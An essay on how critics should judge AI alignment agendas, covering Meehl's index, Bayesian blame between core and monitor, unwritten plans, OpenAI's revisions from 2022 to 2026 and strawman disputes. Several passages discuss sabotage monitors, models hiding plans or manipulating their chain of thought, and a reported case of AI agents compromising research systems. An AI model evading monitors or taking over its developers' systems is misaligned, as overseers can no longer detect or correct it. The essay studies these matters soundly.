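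Suppose a monitor could plausibly catch anywhere from 0 to 100 of 100 sabotage attempts, and it catches 75. One group predicted 80 to 90. The result fell 5 below that range, so the prediction's closeness is 0.95. The range was 10 wide, so its intolerance is 0.90, and Meehl's index, the product of the two, is about 0.86. A second group predicted only that the monitor would catch more than half. That was correct, so its closeness is 1, but the range covered half the possibilities, so its index is only 0.5. Meehl intended a narrow prediction that just misses to be able to outscore a vague one that is correct. To judge a theory's whole record, he averaged the index over its tests and reported the number of tests beside the average.

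The index depends heavily on the *Spielraum*. If earlier work had already shown that monitors of this kind catch between 70 and 95 attempts, the first group's index would fall to 0.48 and the second group's to zero, because the second group's prediction would have ruled out none of the expected results. Proponents will want to call the range wide, and critics will want to call it narrow. The index can also give a bold prediction too high a score. A group that predicted exactly 100 and saw 55 would score 0.55, which is higher than the 0.5 for a correct prediction of more than half. Meehl presented the index as rough and tentative, and a reader is better off looking at the prediction and the size of the miss separately than relying on the index.

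Hayes (2004) objected in *Falsification and the protective belt surrounding entity-postulating theories* that Meehl was recommending verification while calling it falsification. The objection is partly right, since Meehl lets a theory's successes offset its later failures. This is a serious problem for a strict follower of Popper, but not for a Bayesian, who counts both successes and failures as evidence.

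### Disputed numbers

All of these calculations need starting probabilities, and people who disagree about an agenda will disagree about those. Suppose a proponent starts with 0.9 for H and a critic with 0.3, and both accept the other numbers in the invented example. After five failures of the sharp prediction, the proponent is at 0.31 and the critic at 0.02, so both now think the core is probably false. After five failures of the vague prediction, they are at 0.84 and 0.20, so neither has changed their mind much. Sharp tests can therefore settle some disputes between people who started with very different opinions.

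Disagreement about the auxiliary is harder to settle, because it affects how much every test counts. A proponent who says after each failure that the monitor was never much good can keep the core indefinitely. The calculation requires the group's confidence in its monitor before the test, which outsiders can rarely know unless the group wrote it down.

In *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics* (1997), the philosopher Deborah Mayo makes the more basic objection that a calculation from someone's beliefs cannot establish which hypothesis is at fault. For that, scientists have to test the auxiliary itself, which alignment researchers can often do. They could give the monitor some written reasoning that openly describes sabotage and see whether it raises an alarm. If it does, they can no longer blame the monitor so easily. Bayesians would welcome the test too, but Dorling's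 figures for the moon did come from guesses about how astronomers would have bet. Dorling had already reported in 1982 that somewhat different guesses hardly changed the broad result.

The earlier calculation assumed that each new monitor had an independent chance of being good enough. That assumption can also fail, and the effect may be large. If the group builds all five monitors on the same inadequate model, they will all fail for the same reason. Suppose there is an even chance that all five are good enough and an even chance that none is. The probability of H then falls to 0.54 after the first failure and stays there, however many times the group repeats the test. A critic who lists five failures should check whether they all depended on one doubtful assumption, in which case they count for little more than one.

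The core and the auxiliary may also depend on each other. Michael Strevens, in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2001), gave a formula for the effect of learning only that the two are not both true:

new P(H) = P(H) × (1 − P(A | H)) ÷ (1 − P(A | H) × P(H))

With the original numbers, the probability of H falls from 0.70 to 0.54. But suppose written reasoning that reveals a model's plans would also be easy to read, so that the monitor has a 0.8 chance of being good enough if the core is true. The probability of H then falls to 0.32. Blaming the monitor is a much weaker excuse here, because the core itself gave a reason to expect the monitor to work.

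The hardest number to defend is the probability of the bad result if the core is false, because "the core is false" makes no prediction of its own. In the monitoring example, it covers models that deliberately hide their plans, models whose written reasoning has little to do with their answers, and possibilities that nobody has thought of. Setting the number at 0.3 would lower the probability of H only from 0.70 to 0.68 after the first failure, while setting it at 0.9 would lower it to 0.42. Fitelson and Thomason (2008), in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore*, point out that scientists have often observed something that no known theory made likely. In such cases they can't safely leave out the theories they have yet to invent.

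A critic can avoid this problem by comparing the core with one named rival, as Dorling did with the eclipse. This requires only the probability of the result under each view. Comparing these probabilities shows which view the result favours and by how much, but not how probable either view is.

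## Agendas without an authoritative written statement

Critics can't judge how much a failed test should count against an agenda's core unless they know what the core is, and often no document states it. They have to piece it together from papers, forum comments, recorded talks and the memories of people who work on the agenda, who may then reject the result. Some of the written material is also private. Arb Research's reviewers work mostly from papers and blog posts and leave out what they call "gdoc samizdat", Google documents that researchers share privately.

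### How a guess becomes a position

Iterative alignment has no leader, so Arb's reviewers had to work out its theory of impact themselves. Their first survey, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* (2023), listed the necessary beliefs as "imputed assumptions", named OpenAI and Anthropic among those doing the work, and said the reviewers had not seen any of them state the theory. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* kept the word "imputed". The 2025 edition omits it and puts much the same list in quotation marks as the "general theory of change". A critic who starts there could easily mistake the list for a quotation from proponents, refute it line by line, and then hear from a training team that it never held any of those beliefs.

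A critic can still fairly attribute an assumption to a method, because the method may depend on something its users have never said. But the critic then has to show that the method fails without the assumption, not just that the assumption is false.

Critics also have to choose between conflicting statements. Suppose the leader of a monitoring group says in a talk that monitors will keep advanced AI safe. Two members claim in a paper only that their monitor catches half of the sabotage attempts by current models, and a third writes in a forum comment that monitoring will gain a few years at best. A critic will probably quote the leader's claim, because it is short and bold and many readers have heard it. Members who agree with the comment will feel misrepresented, and nobody can point to a text that settles what the group's position is.

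An agenda's proponents may reply that people inside the group understand it better than the critic does. That is often true, but the reply helps only if they say which of the critic's claims is wrong and what should replace it. If they say only that the critic should have come to the workshop, they rule out criticism from anyone who wasn't there.

### What people can't write down

Some knowledge is hard to write down. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick a familiar face out of a crowd without being able to explain how. He thought scientific skill was partly like this, including the sense of which problems are worth pursuing.

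The sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of gas laser, first built in Canada. Collins reported in 1974 that no laboratory had succeeded from written sources alone. Everyone who got the laser working had been in personal contact with someone who already had a working one. Even successful builders didn't always know what they had got right. One electrical lead had to be short, and some builders kept it short only because they had copied the layout of another laser.

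Abram Demski, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, describes something similar in a passage quoted at the end of the 2025 review. After giving roughly the same talk for a year, he discussed it with a colleague, Scott Garrabrant. The conversation was much like their earlier ones, but this time it affected Demski's research. Someone who had read every version of the talk would not have learned why this conversation was different.

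In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins distinguished knowledge that nobody could easily put into words from knowledge that people could write down but don't, perhaps because it is secret or because they don't realize that outsiders lack it. Most of what alignment agendas leave out is probably the second kind, since anyone who can defend a theory of impact in conversation can write it down. Researchers may be unable to explain why one experiment looks more promising to them than another. But nobody can yet show that a group has a good feel for aligning advanced AI, as the laser builders could show that their lasers worked, so the group's unexplained confidence deserves less deference.

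### MIRI's challenge

In December 2022, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers* on behalf of his colleagues Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky. OpenAI had recently posted its plan, "Our approach to alignment research", which relied on using AI systems to help align later ones. Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with the approach but praised OpenAI for stating it, and they challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish plans too. A plan could include branches for questions the company expected to settle later and could leave sensitive details vague, but it had to offer more than a promise to be careful once the company had built AGI. They argued that a written plan puts an organization's crucial assumptions in one place, where people can spot inconsistencies and notice when new information undermines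 them.

The challenge depended on guesswork. Yudkowsky had the impression that neither company had a plan at all. Soares thought it more likely that individuals had different plans, or pieces of plans, and that the companies had not agreed on one. MIRI had not shown either company a draft, and Bensinger warned that the information might be wrong.

MIRI also asked readers to criticize OpenAI's plan before seeing what Yudkowsky and Soares thought of it, and to say whether they were repeating something they had heard from MIRI staff at a gathering. One reader spent about two hours listing objections and then tried to trace their sources. Three seemed original, three came almost directly from MIRI, and the reader couldn't identify the source of the other seven after years of reading MIRI's work and attending related events.

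This reader first wanted to know who endorsed the plan. The reader doubted that OpenAI's leaders did, and so treated it as the view of an alignment team with no control over the rest of the company. Publication had not made the document authoritative. The reader also found the plan unclear about what OpenAI was assuming. If researchers use each new model to help align the next, either the company must hold back the next model until they finish, or the present one must be safe enough in the meantime.

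Still, having a text made criticism much easier, because critics could quote it. OpenAI could dispute their objections, but it couldn't say they had invented the claims. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, thanked the critics and linked to a longer defence of the approach. By the end of January 2023, people had written at least four posts devoted to the plan. Another critique, *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, quotes the plan's claim that "evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it" and objects that experts still disagree about which past work was useful, including RLHF.

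Someone then asked for MIRI's own plan. A MIRI staff member replied that it didn't currently have one. It had fully committed to a set of research directions in 2017 and concluded in late 2020 that they were progressing too slowly. Since then it had supported any idea with a "tiny scrap of hope". The staff member thought that companies building AGI needed a plan more than MIRI did, which is reasonable. But Yudkowsky and Soares had written so much about alignment that a critic could easily have assembled a plan from their essays and refuted it as MIRI's.

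### The plans in print

By the end of 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had swapped positions. Arb Research could find no public alignment agenda from OpenAI, which MIRI had praised for publishing its plan. Google DeepMind had the fullest agenda, the technical approach that Shah and colleagues published in April 2025. It comes closest to what MIRI wanted because it lists its assumptions and explains what depends on each. But it appeared more than two years after MIRI's challenge, so it is hard to give MIRI much credit for it. A research paper also doesn't bind the company that employs its authors, so a critic may still ask who endorses it.

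Arb's reviewers list several partial documents for Anthropic, including a set of recommended research directions and what they call "an old vague view". Two others, known as the checklist and the bumpers, are essays by Sam Bowman, who leads one of the company's safety teams. A critic must either choose one document or combine several into a plan that nobody at Anthropic wrote.

OpenAI's agenda is even harder to pin down. Much of its public safety work is in the long reports that accompany new models, and the reviewers doubt that one can treat the company as a single agent. They quote its chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying of researchers that "they're going to work on what they're going to work on".

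All three companies also publish risk frameworks, which set out the tests and safeguards they will use as models become more dangerous. Critics shouldn't mistake these for alignment agendas, because a company can promise not to release a model it can't make safe and still not explain how its research will make one safe.

### Maps by outsiders

Where proponents have not described their agendas, other people have tried to. In August 2022 Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland published an overview titled "(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why". *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) reviewed the research literature from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. That method relies less on rumour, but a list of a company's papers does not show which of them the company is counting on.

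The Shallow Review has the broadest coverage. Its reviewers say they are not specialists in almost any of it, and that they spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and two hours in 2025. According to the survey's *Methodology* page, they gathered more than 3,000 links for the 2025 edition, used language models to filter and sort them, then went through them by hand. They asked ten friends to review the draft and 50 researchers to look quickly at the parts they knew best. They also contacted people from most of the agendas that seemed inactive. Proponents therefore checked some entries, but they may not have approved every description.

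Some corrections were substantial. Nora Ammann, who works on a plan to build AI with formal safety guarantees, explained in the 2024 edition that she usually thinks of it as defining which states of the world are safe, rather than capturing people's preferences about the future. A critic relying on the preference-based description might have written an essay about how hard it is to discover what people prefer. In 2025 a commenter from AE Studio reported that the review gave invented titles for three of the company's works, though the links were right, and cited a critique that didn't exist.

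Other details need checking. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the philosopher David Chalmers among its "names", but neither is credited as an author on any of the three works it cites. The estimated staff for iterative alignment was about 1,000 in 2023 and "more than 500" in 2025, even though the reviewers thought the field was growing by about 20% a year. The estimates are evidently too rough to show a trend.

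The surveys are most useful for spotting that an agenda has ended, but they rarely explain why. In 2023 one of the reviewers wrote that the field's live agendas had changed completely in five years, and complained that nobody kept track of what researchers had abandoned or renamed. The 2024 "Graveyard" includes MIRI's work on agent foundations, the theory of what agents are and how they reason. Yet the 2025 edition lists agent foundations as live, with ten outputs, because people elsewhere continued the work. A critic who saw only the Graveyard might have concluded that all work on the subject had stopped.

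An idea can also disappear under one name and return under another. In 2023 the reviewers listed "externalised reasoning oversight", getting a model to reason in readable English and checking what it wrote, as an agenda at Anthropic. In 2024 they moved it to the agendas without public output. By 2025 they listed 17 outputs under chain-of-thought monitoring, a very similar idea.

Mergers are just as hard to interpret. The 2023 survey had separate entries for two plans to make AI provably safe, and its author hoped they would merge. The 2025 entry on "Guaranteed-Safe AI" reuses wording from both. The researchers may have combined their plans, or the reviewers may have put them under one heading. An objection to one of the original plans may not apply to the other.

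### A proponent's list of mistakes

In August 2022 Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* to correct outsiders' errors. Hilton listed five false beliefs: that OpenAI was not working on ways to align models too capable for people to supervise, that most of its alignment researchers had left for Anthropic, that it was purely for-profit, that it was unaware of the dangers of a race to build AGI, and that its leaders dismissed the risk of human extinction. Hilton also confirmed some unflattering impressions, including that about 100 researchers worked on capabilities and only 30 on alignment.

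The post is most helpful where it gives checkable facts. Of the seven people on OpenAI's main alignment team when Anthropic's founders left, four were still at OpenAI and none had gone to Anthropic. But the count excluded interpretability, and Hilton acknowledged that most of OpenAI's interpretability research stopped after the split. Someone who counted interpretability as alignment work had a better case than the word "misconception" suggests. Hilton later added that the figures did not give a complete picture.

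Proponents can also answer a weaker criticism than the one critics make. To show that OpenAI knew about the dangers of a race, Hilton cited its promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI. A critic could accept this and still complain that OpenAI was making the race worse. Hilton partly conceded that point elsewhere in the post, writing that the release of GPT-3 had contributed to a competitive spirit around language models.

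In March 2026 Hilton added a note saying that many of the claims were no longer true and many of the opinions had changed, and warning that OpenAI and its leaders tend to make misleading statements. Altman and Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer, had reviewed the original draft. An employee's count of staff may be reliable even when their account of the leaders' beliefs is not, since employees depend partly on what the leaders tell them.

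### Reasons not to write a plan

Early research can suffer if researchers have to present it as a plan too soon. According to a MIRI colleague, Garrabrant saw "embedded agency", which concerns agents that are part of the world they reason about, mainly as a cluster of related problems and confusions. If a funder demanded a theory of impact for such work, the researchers might invent one they hardly believed and then feel obliged to defend it. Arb's reviewers admit that they mostly capture problems that are clear enough to write a paper about. If funders rely on surveys like theirs, researchers have a reason to avoid questions they can't yet state neatly.

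Writing also takes time from research. Google DeepMind's description of its approach is 145 pages long, which a group of two or three people could not reasonably produce. Bensinger accepted that companies might have to leave out ideas that would help others build more capable AI, or that are too strange to explain properly in public.

These are good reasons to keep a statement short or provisional, but they rarely justify having none. A small group could state on one dated page what it is trying, why it might help and which members agree. It could also say that it is still exploring and has no plan, as MIRI did. A company training the most capable models owes people more detail, because they have to live with the results if its unstated assumptions are wrong. A group that publishes no statement has little reason to complain when a critic quotes its leader accurately, gives the date and says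 that no fuller statement exists.

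## Agendas that change before the critique appears

A critic who has a written plan to work from may still find it out of date by the time the critique appears. A simple model, with invented numbers, gives an idea of how fast this can happen. Suppose a group revises its agenda once a year on average, and a revision is equally likely at any moment. If L is the number of months between a critic's reading of the plan and the publication of the critique, the chance that the critique still meets the version it addresses is

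exp(−L/12)

That comes to about 78% for a delay of three months, 47% for nine and 22% for eighteen.

The model is too harsh on slow critics because it assumes that every revision answers their objection. Many revisions leave the criticised claim unchanged. If only one in four changes it, the chance that the objection still applies after eighteen months rises to 69%. In Lakatos's terms, an objection to an agenda's hard core should last longer than an objection to its protective belt. Revisions also don't come at random. They tend to follow new AI models, failed experiments and the departure of leaders. Sometimes a group revises its plan because of the critique, in which case the critic has succeeded even though the critique describes a plan that nobody holds any more.

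Responding quickly can also introduce errors. Two days after OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* (2026) appeared, Fortune (2026) reported that several of the company's teams had stopped holding office hours because AI agents now solved researchers' problems. The post mentions falling attendance at several teams' office hours, but only one team that had stopped holding them.

### Four years of one plan

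Since 2022, OpenAI has repeatedly revised its plan to have AI do alignment research. The main versions are public, so readers can check which objections still apply after the revisions.

The first version, OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), had three parts. OpenAI would train models on human feedback, which it did not expect to be enough for AGI. It would then train models to help people judge work that is hard to check. For example, one model criticized its own summaries, and people who read the criticisms found 50% more flaws in the summaries. Finally, it would train models to do alignment research, while people increasingly reviewed the research instead of doing it. OpenAI chose this plan because nobody knew a solution that would work for AI of any ability, and finding one was probably very hard. Building a system that could do alignment research better than people seemed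 more practical. OpenAI listed the plan's weaknesses, including too little work on interpretability, and said the plan would need to change.

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The central idea, as summarized in AXRP's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), was still to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher of about human level and then use it to solve the rest of the problem. But OpenAI now aimed to align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. It was unsure how fast the technology would develop, so it chose the harder target. It set a deadline of four years and promised 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. It also added checks that the first plan had lacked, such as automated searches of a model's internals and tests on models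 deliberately trained to be misaligned. OpenAI added in a footnote that solving the problem included convincing the machine learning and safety communities that it had been solved. Outsiders therefore had a date and a standard by which to judge the plan.

OpenAI disbanded the team, then about 25 people, in May 2024. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it never received anything close to the promised amount. Leike resigned, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that the company needed rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop. Kahn took this to mean much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical work for future ones. Altman and Brockman had given a reason for a different approach, but they didn't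 explain what would happen to the four-year goal.

OpenAI's later statement, *How we think about safety and alignment*, kept the bet that AI could help align superintelligence but called it "not yet proven". It set no deadline and promised no specific amount of computing power. It also said that OpenAI no longer thought of AGI as a sudden event and now expected a series of increasingly useful systems. The 2022 plan had already expected the transition to be "somewhat continuous", so this was a smaller change than it might seem.

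A larger change came in October 2025, when Altman and Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, announced new targets on a livestream: an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028. The earlier goal had been a researcher for alignment, whereas this one would work on AI in general. Reports differed on how much they had promised. The Information described the 2028 target as systems that could do "more advanced AI research", while *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) described it as a fully automated researcher. In June 2026, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) said only that AI systems might do "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028, working with people. It argued that AI doing AI research would soon determine the pace of progress, and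 that people would need its help to make enough progress on alignment.

In September 2026 OpenAI declared the intern goal met. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reported that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. That is compatible with the definition, which allows for human direction and sets no success rate.

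On the same day, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, was much less confident about alignment. OpenAI had bet mainly on chain-of-thought monitoring to check its alignment methods, but its evaluations indicated that it could rely on this less and less. Models were getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and could do more without writing their reasoning down. Pachocki still wanted an automated researcher, but concluded that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Pachocki called for voluntary slowdowns until companies had to meet shared safety standards.

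### The objections of December 2022

*My thoughts on OpenAI's alignment plan* (2022) is a long critique written in about a week in response to MIRI's challenge. It appeared four months after the first version of the plan and six months before the second, so the version it criticized was still current. The critic liked the aim of building AI assistants for alignment research but listed six steps that had to succeed, and judged that OpenAI had adequately discussed only the first, building the assistant. For example, the plan did not cover how OpenAI would decide when it was safe to build a more powerful assistant.

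The table follows six of the critic's objections through the later versions.

| Objection | July 2023 | 2024 to 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies will use AI researchers mainly to make AI more capable | Partly answered by the promised computing power | Stands; the team is gone | Stronger; the goal is now a general AI researcher |
| Measures of progress won't detect a deceptive model | Partly answered by the planned tests | Partly answered | Stands; monitoring is weakening |
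| OpenAI has no way to decide when to build a more powerful assistant | Stands | Partly answered by a risk framework | Partly answered; OpenAI has paused some training |
| Competition will push companies to hurry | Stands | Stands | Stands; Pachocki largely agrees |
| The plan is much weaker if capabilities jump | Stands | Stands | Stands |
| Companies will turn language models into agents | Stands | Stands | Came true |

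Under the simple model, a plan has about a 2% chance of going four years without a revision, and OpenAI did revise this one repeatedly. Yet all six objections still apply. Most concern the decision to hand research to AI, or how companies will behave once they can do so, and the revisions hardly affected either.

The first objection has gained the most force. The critic expected companies to use AI assistants mainly for capabilities research, because they already spent more on it than on alignment and were competing with one another. OpenAI now answers that an automated AI researcher "can also be" an alignment researcher. That is true, but it leaves open how much of the work will go to alignment. Pachocki adds that OpenAI steers its research towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI increasingly drives its own development. He says the company sees no other way to remain at the frontier,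 which is the incentive the critic had warned about.

The critic also doubted the plan's reassurance that language models don't pursue goals of their own "out of the box", arguing that companies would have strong reasons to turn them into agents. By August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were getting 3.1 eight-hour days of work from AI agents for each day a person worked. The later versions of the plan no longer include this reassurance.

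Leike and the critic both misjudged how easy it would be to get extra computing power. Leike had written that it would be "much easier to request" than a halt to work that colleagues were excited about. The critic agreed, but thought that companies would still have to ask people to stop. According to Kahn's sources, OpenAI's managers repeatedly turned down the Superalignment team's requests for computing power. OpenAI did stop some work in July 2026, when it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research systems.

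The objection that OpenAI has no procedure for slowing down is therefore out of date. A better objection today is that pausing one model may do little to slow a company's research as a whole. In August, OpenAI put new security restrictions on Astra, its newest class of model. By the company's own figures, the computing power allocated to Astra in the training work it analyzed fell by 59.2% in the following week, but other models took up about 85% of what Astra lost.

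### Telling learning from evasion

Revising a plan is not a fault in itself, since a group that never did so would be ignoring evidence. A revision is more likely to reflect learning if the group announced it, tied it to evidence, and took on new commitments that outsiders can check. Critics can't know that their target has moved unless the group announces the change, and they need the evidence to tell whether the group found something out or just wanted to escape an awkward promise. The demand for new commitments is close to Lakatos's demand for new predictions, since a group that withdraws a claim without replacing it has only made itself harder to refute.

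The Superalignment plan did well on this test when it first appeared. OpenAI announced it prominently and added a deadline, resources and a standard of success. It mentioned promising early experiments but didn't say which result had changed its mind. The promise of computing power turned out to be harder to check than it looked. One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team whether the promise meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. Critics should therefore check later whether a group kept the commitments that made its latest revision look good.

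OpenAI handled the later changes worse. When it closed the team, it removed commitments without citing any finding that made them unnecessary. Its 2026 statements set a date for an automated AI researcher but none for solving alignment, and they don't mention that the automated researcher was once meant specifically for alignment.

Pachocki's essay is better on the first two points, because he openly admits that a method OpenAI relied on is weakening and gives reasons that other researchers can investigate. Its commitments are vaguer. He says OpenAI will withhold further scaling "as needed", but he doesn't name any result that would require this.

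The test can be unfair to a group that discovers it can't reach its goal. Such a group may have nothing to promise instead, and shouldn't invent something, but it can still say which claim it is withdrawing and why.

### Did the whole field's plan drift?

*What just happened?* (Ngo, August 2026) makes a similar charge against alignment research as a whole. Richard Ngo, who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, says the field originally planned to advance alignment faster than capabilities, but researchers at the leading companies gradually came to accept almost any argument that building more capable AI would help safety. For example, some safety-minded researchers at OpenAI worked on WebGPT, a model that could search the internet, partly because looking things up might make models more honest. WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, which drew many billions of dollars into AI.

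Ngo especially criticizes arguments about an "overhang", a stock of unused resources, such as computer chips, that could make AI improve suddenly once someone used it. Some researchers argued that faster progress now would use up the overhang and make later progress slower and safer. Ngo objects that people applied this argument to whatever they wanted to speed up and assumed that something else would hold AI back later. The argument is also unfalsifiable in practice, because its defenders can always imagine a worse world in which nobody had hurried.

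One commenter replied that this misstated the argument. The commenter said its defenders had never denied that hurrying would bring dangerous AI sooner. They claimed that fewer chips would exist when it arrived, so progress through the dangerous stage would take longer. Ngo worried that different people would defend different versions and asked for a written one to respond to, but the commenter knew of no great one. As with agendas that nobody has written down, neither the critic nor the defender could show whether the argument had changed.

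Sam Marks, who leads an AI supervision team at Anthropic, wrote the most detailed reply. Marks agreed that the overhang arguments looked bad or half-baked in retrospect, and was prepared to change course if the field's practical research had done more harm than good. But Marks wanted the harm carefully compared with the benefits, noting that today's models mostly refrain from causing havoc and that many reason in language people can read. Ngo answered that nobody can reliably work out what would have happened otherwise, and that the main charge was rationalization.

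That answer weakens the essay's case. The history of WebGPT is good evidence that the boundary between alignment and capabilities work blurred, but it doesn't establish anyone's motives. Another commenter pointed out that many of those criticized had always accepted some acceleration if the benefits outweighed it. To show that they failed by their own standard, a critic has to weigh those benefits. It is also unclear how widely the field held the original plan. Ngo concedes that the plan seems to have done little to guide MIRI, and commenters disagreed about whether gaining influence for safety-minded people had been part of the strategy from the start. If that goal was added later, as one of them suspected, those who added it should lose some credibility.

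Ngo proposes that people state the cruxes behind their major decisions, and then either admit when events disprove those cruxes or announce that they have changed them. Ngo would rather hear this from individuals, because a group statement leaves nobody clearly responsible. Jan Kulveit, a researcher in Prague, doubted that most people could bear the consequences of the restraint the essay asks for. In early 2023, Kulveit's group had thought of several ways to make language models more capable and kept quiet about them. The group got almost no credit for that, and for some time had trouble keeping staff and raising money.

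Ngo has already changed the essay. He had accused Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, of being unwilling to hold back an influential OpenAI paper on how models improve with scale. Commenters replied that OpenAI had delayed the paper by about six months and that, according to one person's source, Amodei had opposed publishing it. Ngo marked the accusation as retracted and linked to the evidence.

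## Telling a critic's misreading from a proponent's retreat

Ngo could withdraw the accusation against Amodei because other people knew what had happened to one paper. Disputes about what an agenda's proponents claimed are usually harder to settle. The proponents say "we never claimed that", the critic insists they did, and readers tend to believe the side they already trusted. The dates and wording of earlier statements often show whether the critic attacked a strawman or the proponents retreated to a weaker claim.

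### Strawmen, weak men and hollow men

The simplest strawman is a distorted version of what someone said. In an example from *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014), a paper on fallacies, one philosopher says many people want to change an expensive and stressful system of job interviews. Another replies that abandoning the system would be a mistake, although nobody had proposed that.

A critic can also mislead people while quoting accurately. Talisse and Aikin, in *Two Forms of the Straw Man* (2006), described critics who refute a relatively weak opponent and present this as a defeat for the whole side. Ribeiro's *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (2008) calls this the "selection form", and it is also called the weak man. The critic may instead pick a weak argument. For example, supporters of local food give several reasons for it, and a critic refutes only the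 one about fuel for transport, then dismisses the movement.

*Straw man* (Aikin and Casey, 2017) lists a third form, the hollow man, in which the critic invents a foolish view and attributes it to nobody in particular. The phrase "some say" is a common sign. A critic who writes that "some safety researchers think a monitor makes every other safeguard unnecessary" should be able to name one such researcher.

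Attacking a weak argument is sometimes reasonable, since it may have many adherents and clearing it away can improve the discussion. According to *Don't Feed The Trolls*, the fault lies in using the easy victory to end the argument early or to make opponents look unworthy of an answer. The economist Bryan Caplan, quoted in *What are the limits of the weak man*, grades attacks on a group's foolish position by whether none, some, many or most of its adherents hold it. For an alignment agenda, the adherents' influence matters too. Critics should still refute a foolish position held by only one person if that person decides which models a company releases.

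Readers who know an agenda only through its critics can't spot any of this. As Aikin and Casey point out, people can detect a misrepresentation only if they know the correct version.

### Retreats, and who makes them

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel introduced the term motte-and-bailey in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005) to describe postmodernist writing. One of his examples is Berger and Luckmann's *The Social Construction of Reality*. By his account, they explain early on that they mean the construction of beliefs, not of reality. The title makes an exciting claim, which the explanation reduces to a safe one. AI researchers can do the same by giving a paper a title that claims more than its abstract.

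Shackel objected on the Practical Ethics blog in 2014 to the common practice of calling this a fallacy. He argued that a fallacy is a bad argument, whereas a motte-and-bailey doctrine is a body of claims, some bold and some easy to defend. People commit a fallacy when they exploit the doctrine, most crudely by offering evidence for the modest claim as if it supported the bold one. When different people make the two claims, none of them has argued badly, so the accusation of a fallacy fails. But Shackel thinks critics may still blame those who say they adhere to the same doctrine, because the people making the bold claim rely on the people defending the modest one to deflect criticism.

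That seems right for researchers who have signed a common plan, but not for two researchers who use the same method. This objection applies to one of Shackel's examples. After the physicist Alan Sokal got a parody of postmodernism into an academic journal, the literary scholar Stanley Fish replied that sociologists of science accept that the world is real and say only that people construct the vocabularies they use to describe it. Shackel calls this a retreat, but Fish was reporting what other people believed, so it was a retreat only if those people had earlier claimed more.

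Proponents can also accuse critics of attacking a strawman to cover a retreat. Boudry and Braeckman's *Immunizing Strategies and Epistemic Defense Mechanisms* describes pseudoscientists who switch between versions of a theory, then use their own ambiguity to accuse critics of misrepresenting them. Readers therefore can't tell whether such a complaint is justified without checking the record of what the proponents claimed.

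### Checking the record

Telling a misreading from a retreat starts with finding the exact words of the strong claim and who said them, when, to whom and how firmly. The next step is to look for what the same person said after the criticism appeared.

The date matters because a modest statement from before the critique supports the proponent, while one that first appears afterwards suggests a retreat. The audience matters because a guess at a workshop commits a researcher to less than a sentence in a grant proposal does. Walton argues in *The straw man fallacy* that one should judge a speaker's commitments by the type of conversation the speaker was supposed to be having. Firmness matters because "we aim to stop sabotage" states a goal, which a group can hold while expecting to fail.

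Suppose a critic writes that a group "says its monitor will stop sabotage by AI", and objects that models can hide their plans. The group's leader replies, "We never claimed that. We expect to catch some careless attempts." Whether the critic misread the group or the leader is retreating depends on whether the critic can find an earlier statement in which the group said the monitor would stop sabotage.

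| What the record shows | Verdict | What should happen next |
|---|---|---|
| The phrase comes from a newspaper headline, and the group has always said "some careless attempts" | Strawman | The critic withdraws the objection |
| An admirer with no role in the group wrote it in a forum comment | Weakest defender | The critic may answer the admirer, but not count this against the agenda |
| The leader said it to a funder in March and says it again in September | Retreat | The leader defends the claim or gives it up for good |
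| The leader's deputy wrote it in the group's grant proposal and still believes it, but the leader never did | Different views in one group | The group says which claim its plan depends on |

In the third case, if there were no September statement, the leader might have changed their mind in the spring, but "we never claimed that" would still be false. In the fourth, the leader told the truth about their own opinion but was wrong to say "we". If the leader also signed the proposal, Shackel's broader charge applies, because the group used the deputy's claim to raise money and the leader's claim to answer criticism.

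When the record is incomplete, what the group wants people to do can help show which claim it is relying on. It can reasonably ask them to fund a monitor alongside other safeguards even if the monitor catches only careless attempts, but asking them to drop the other safeguards makes sense only if the strong claim is true, whatever its leader now says.

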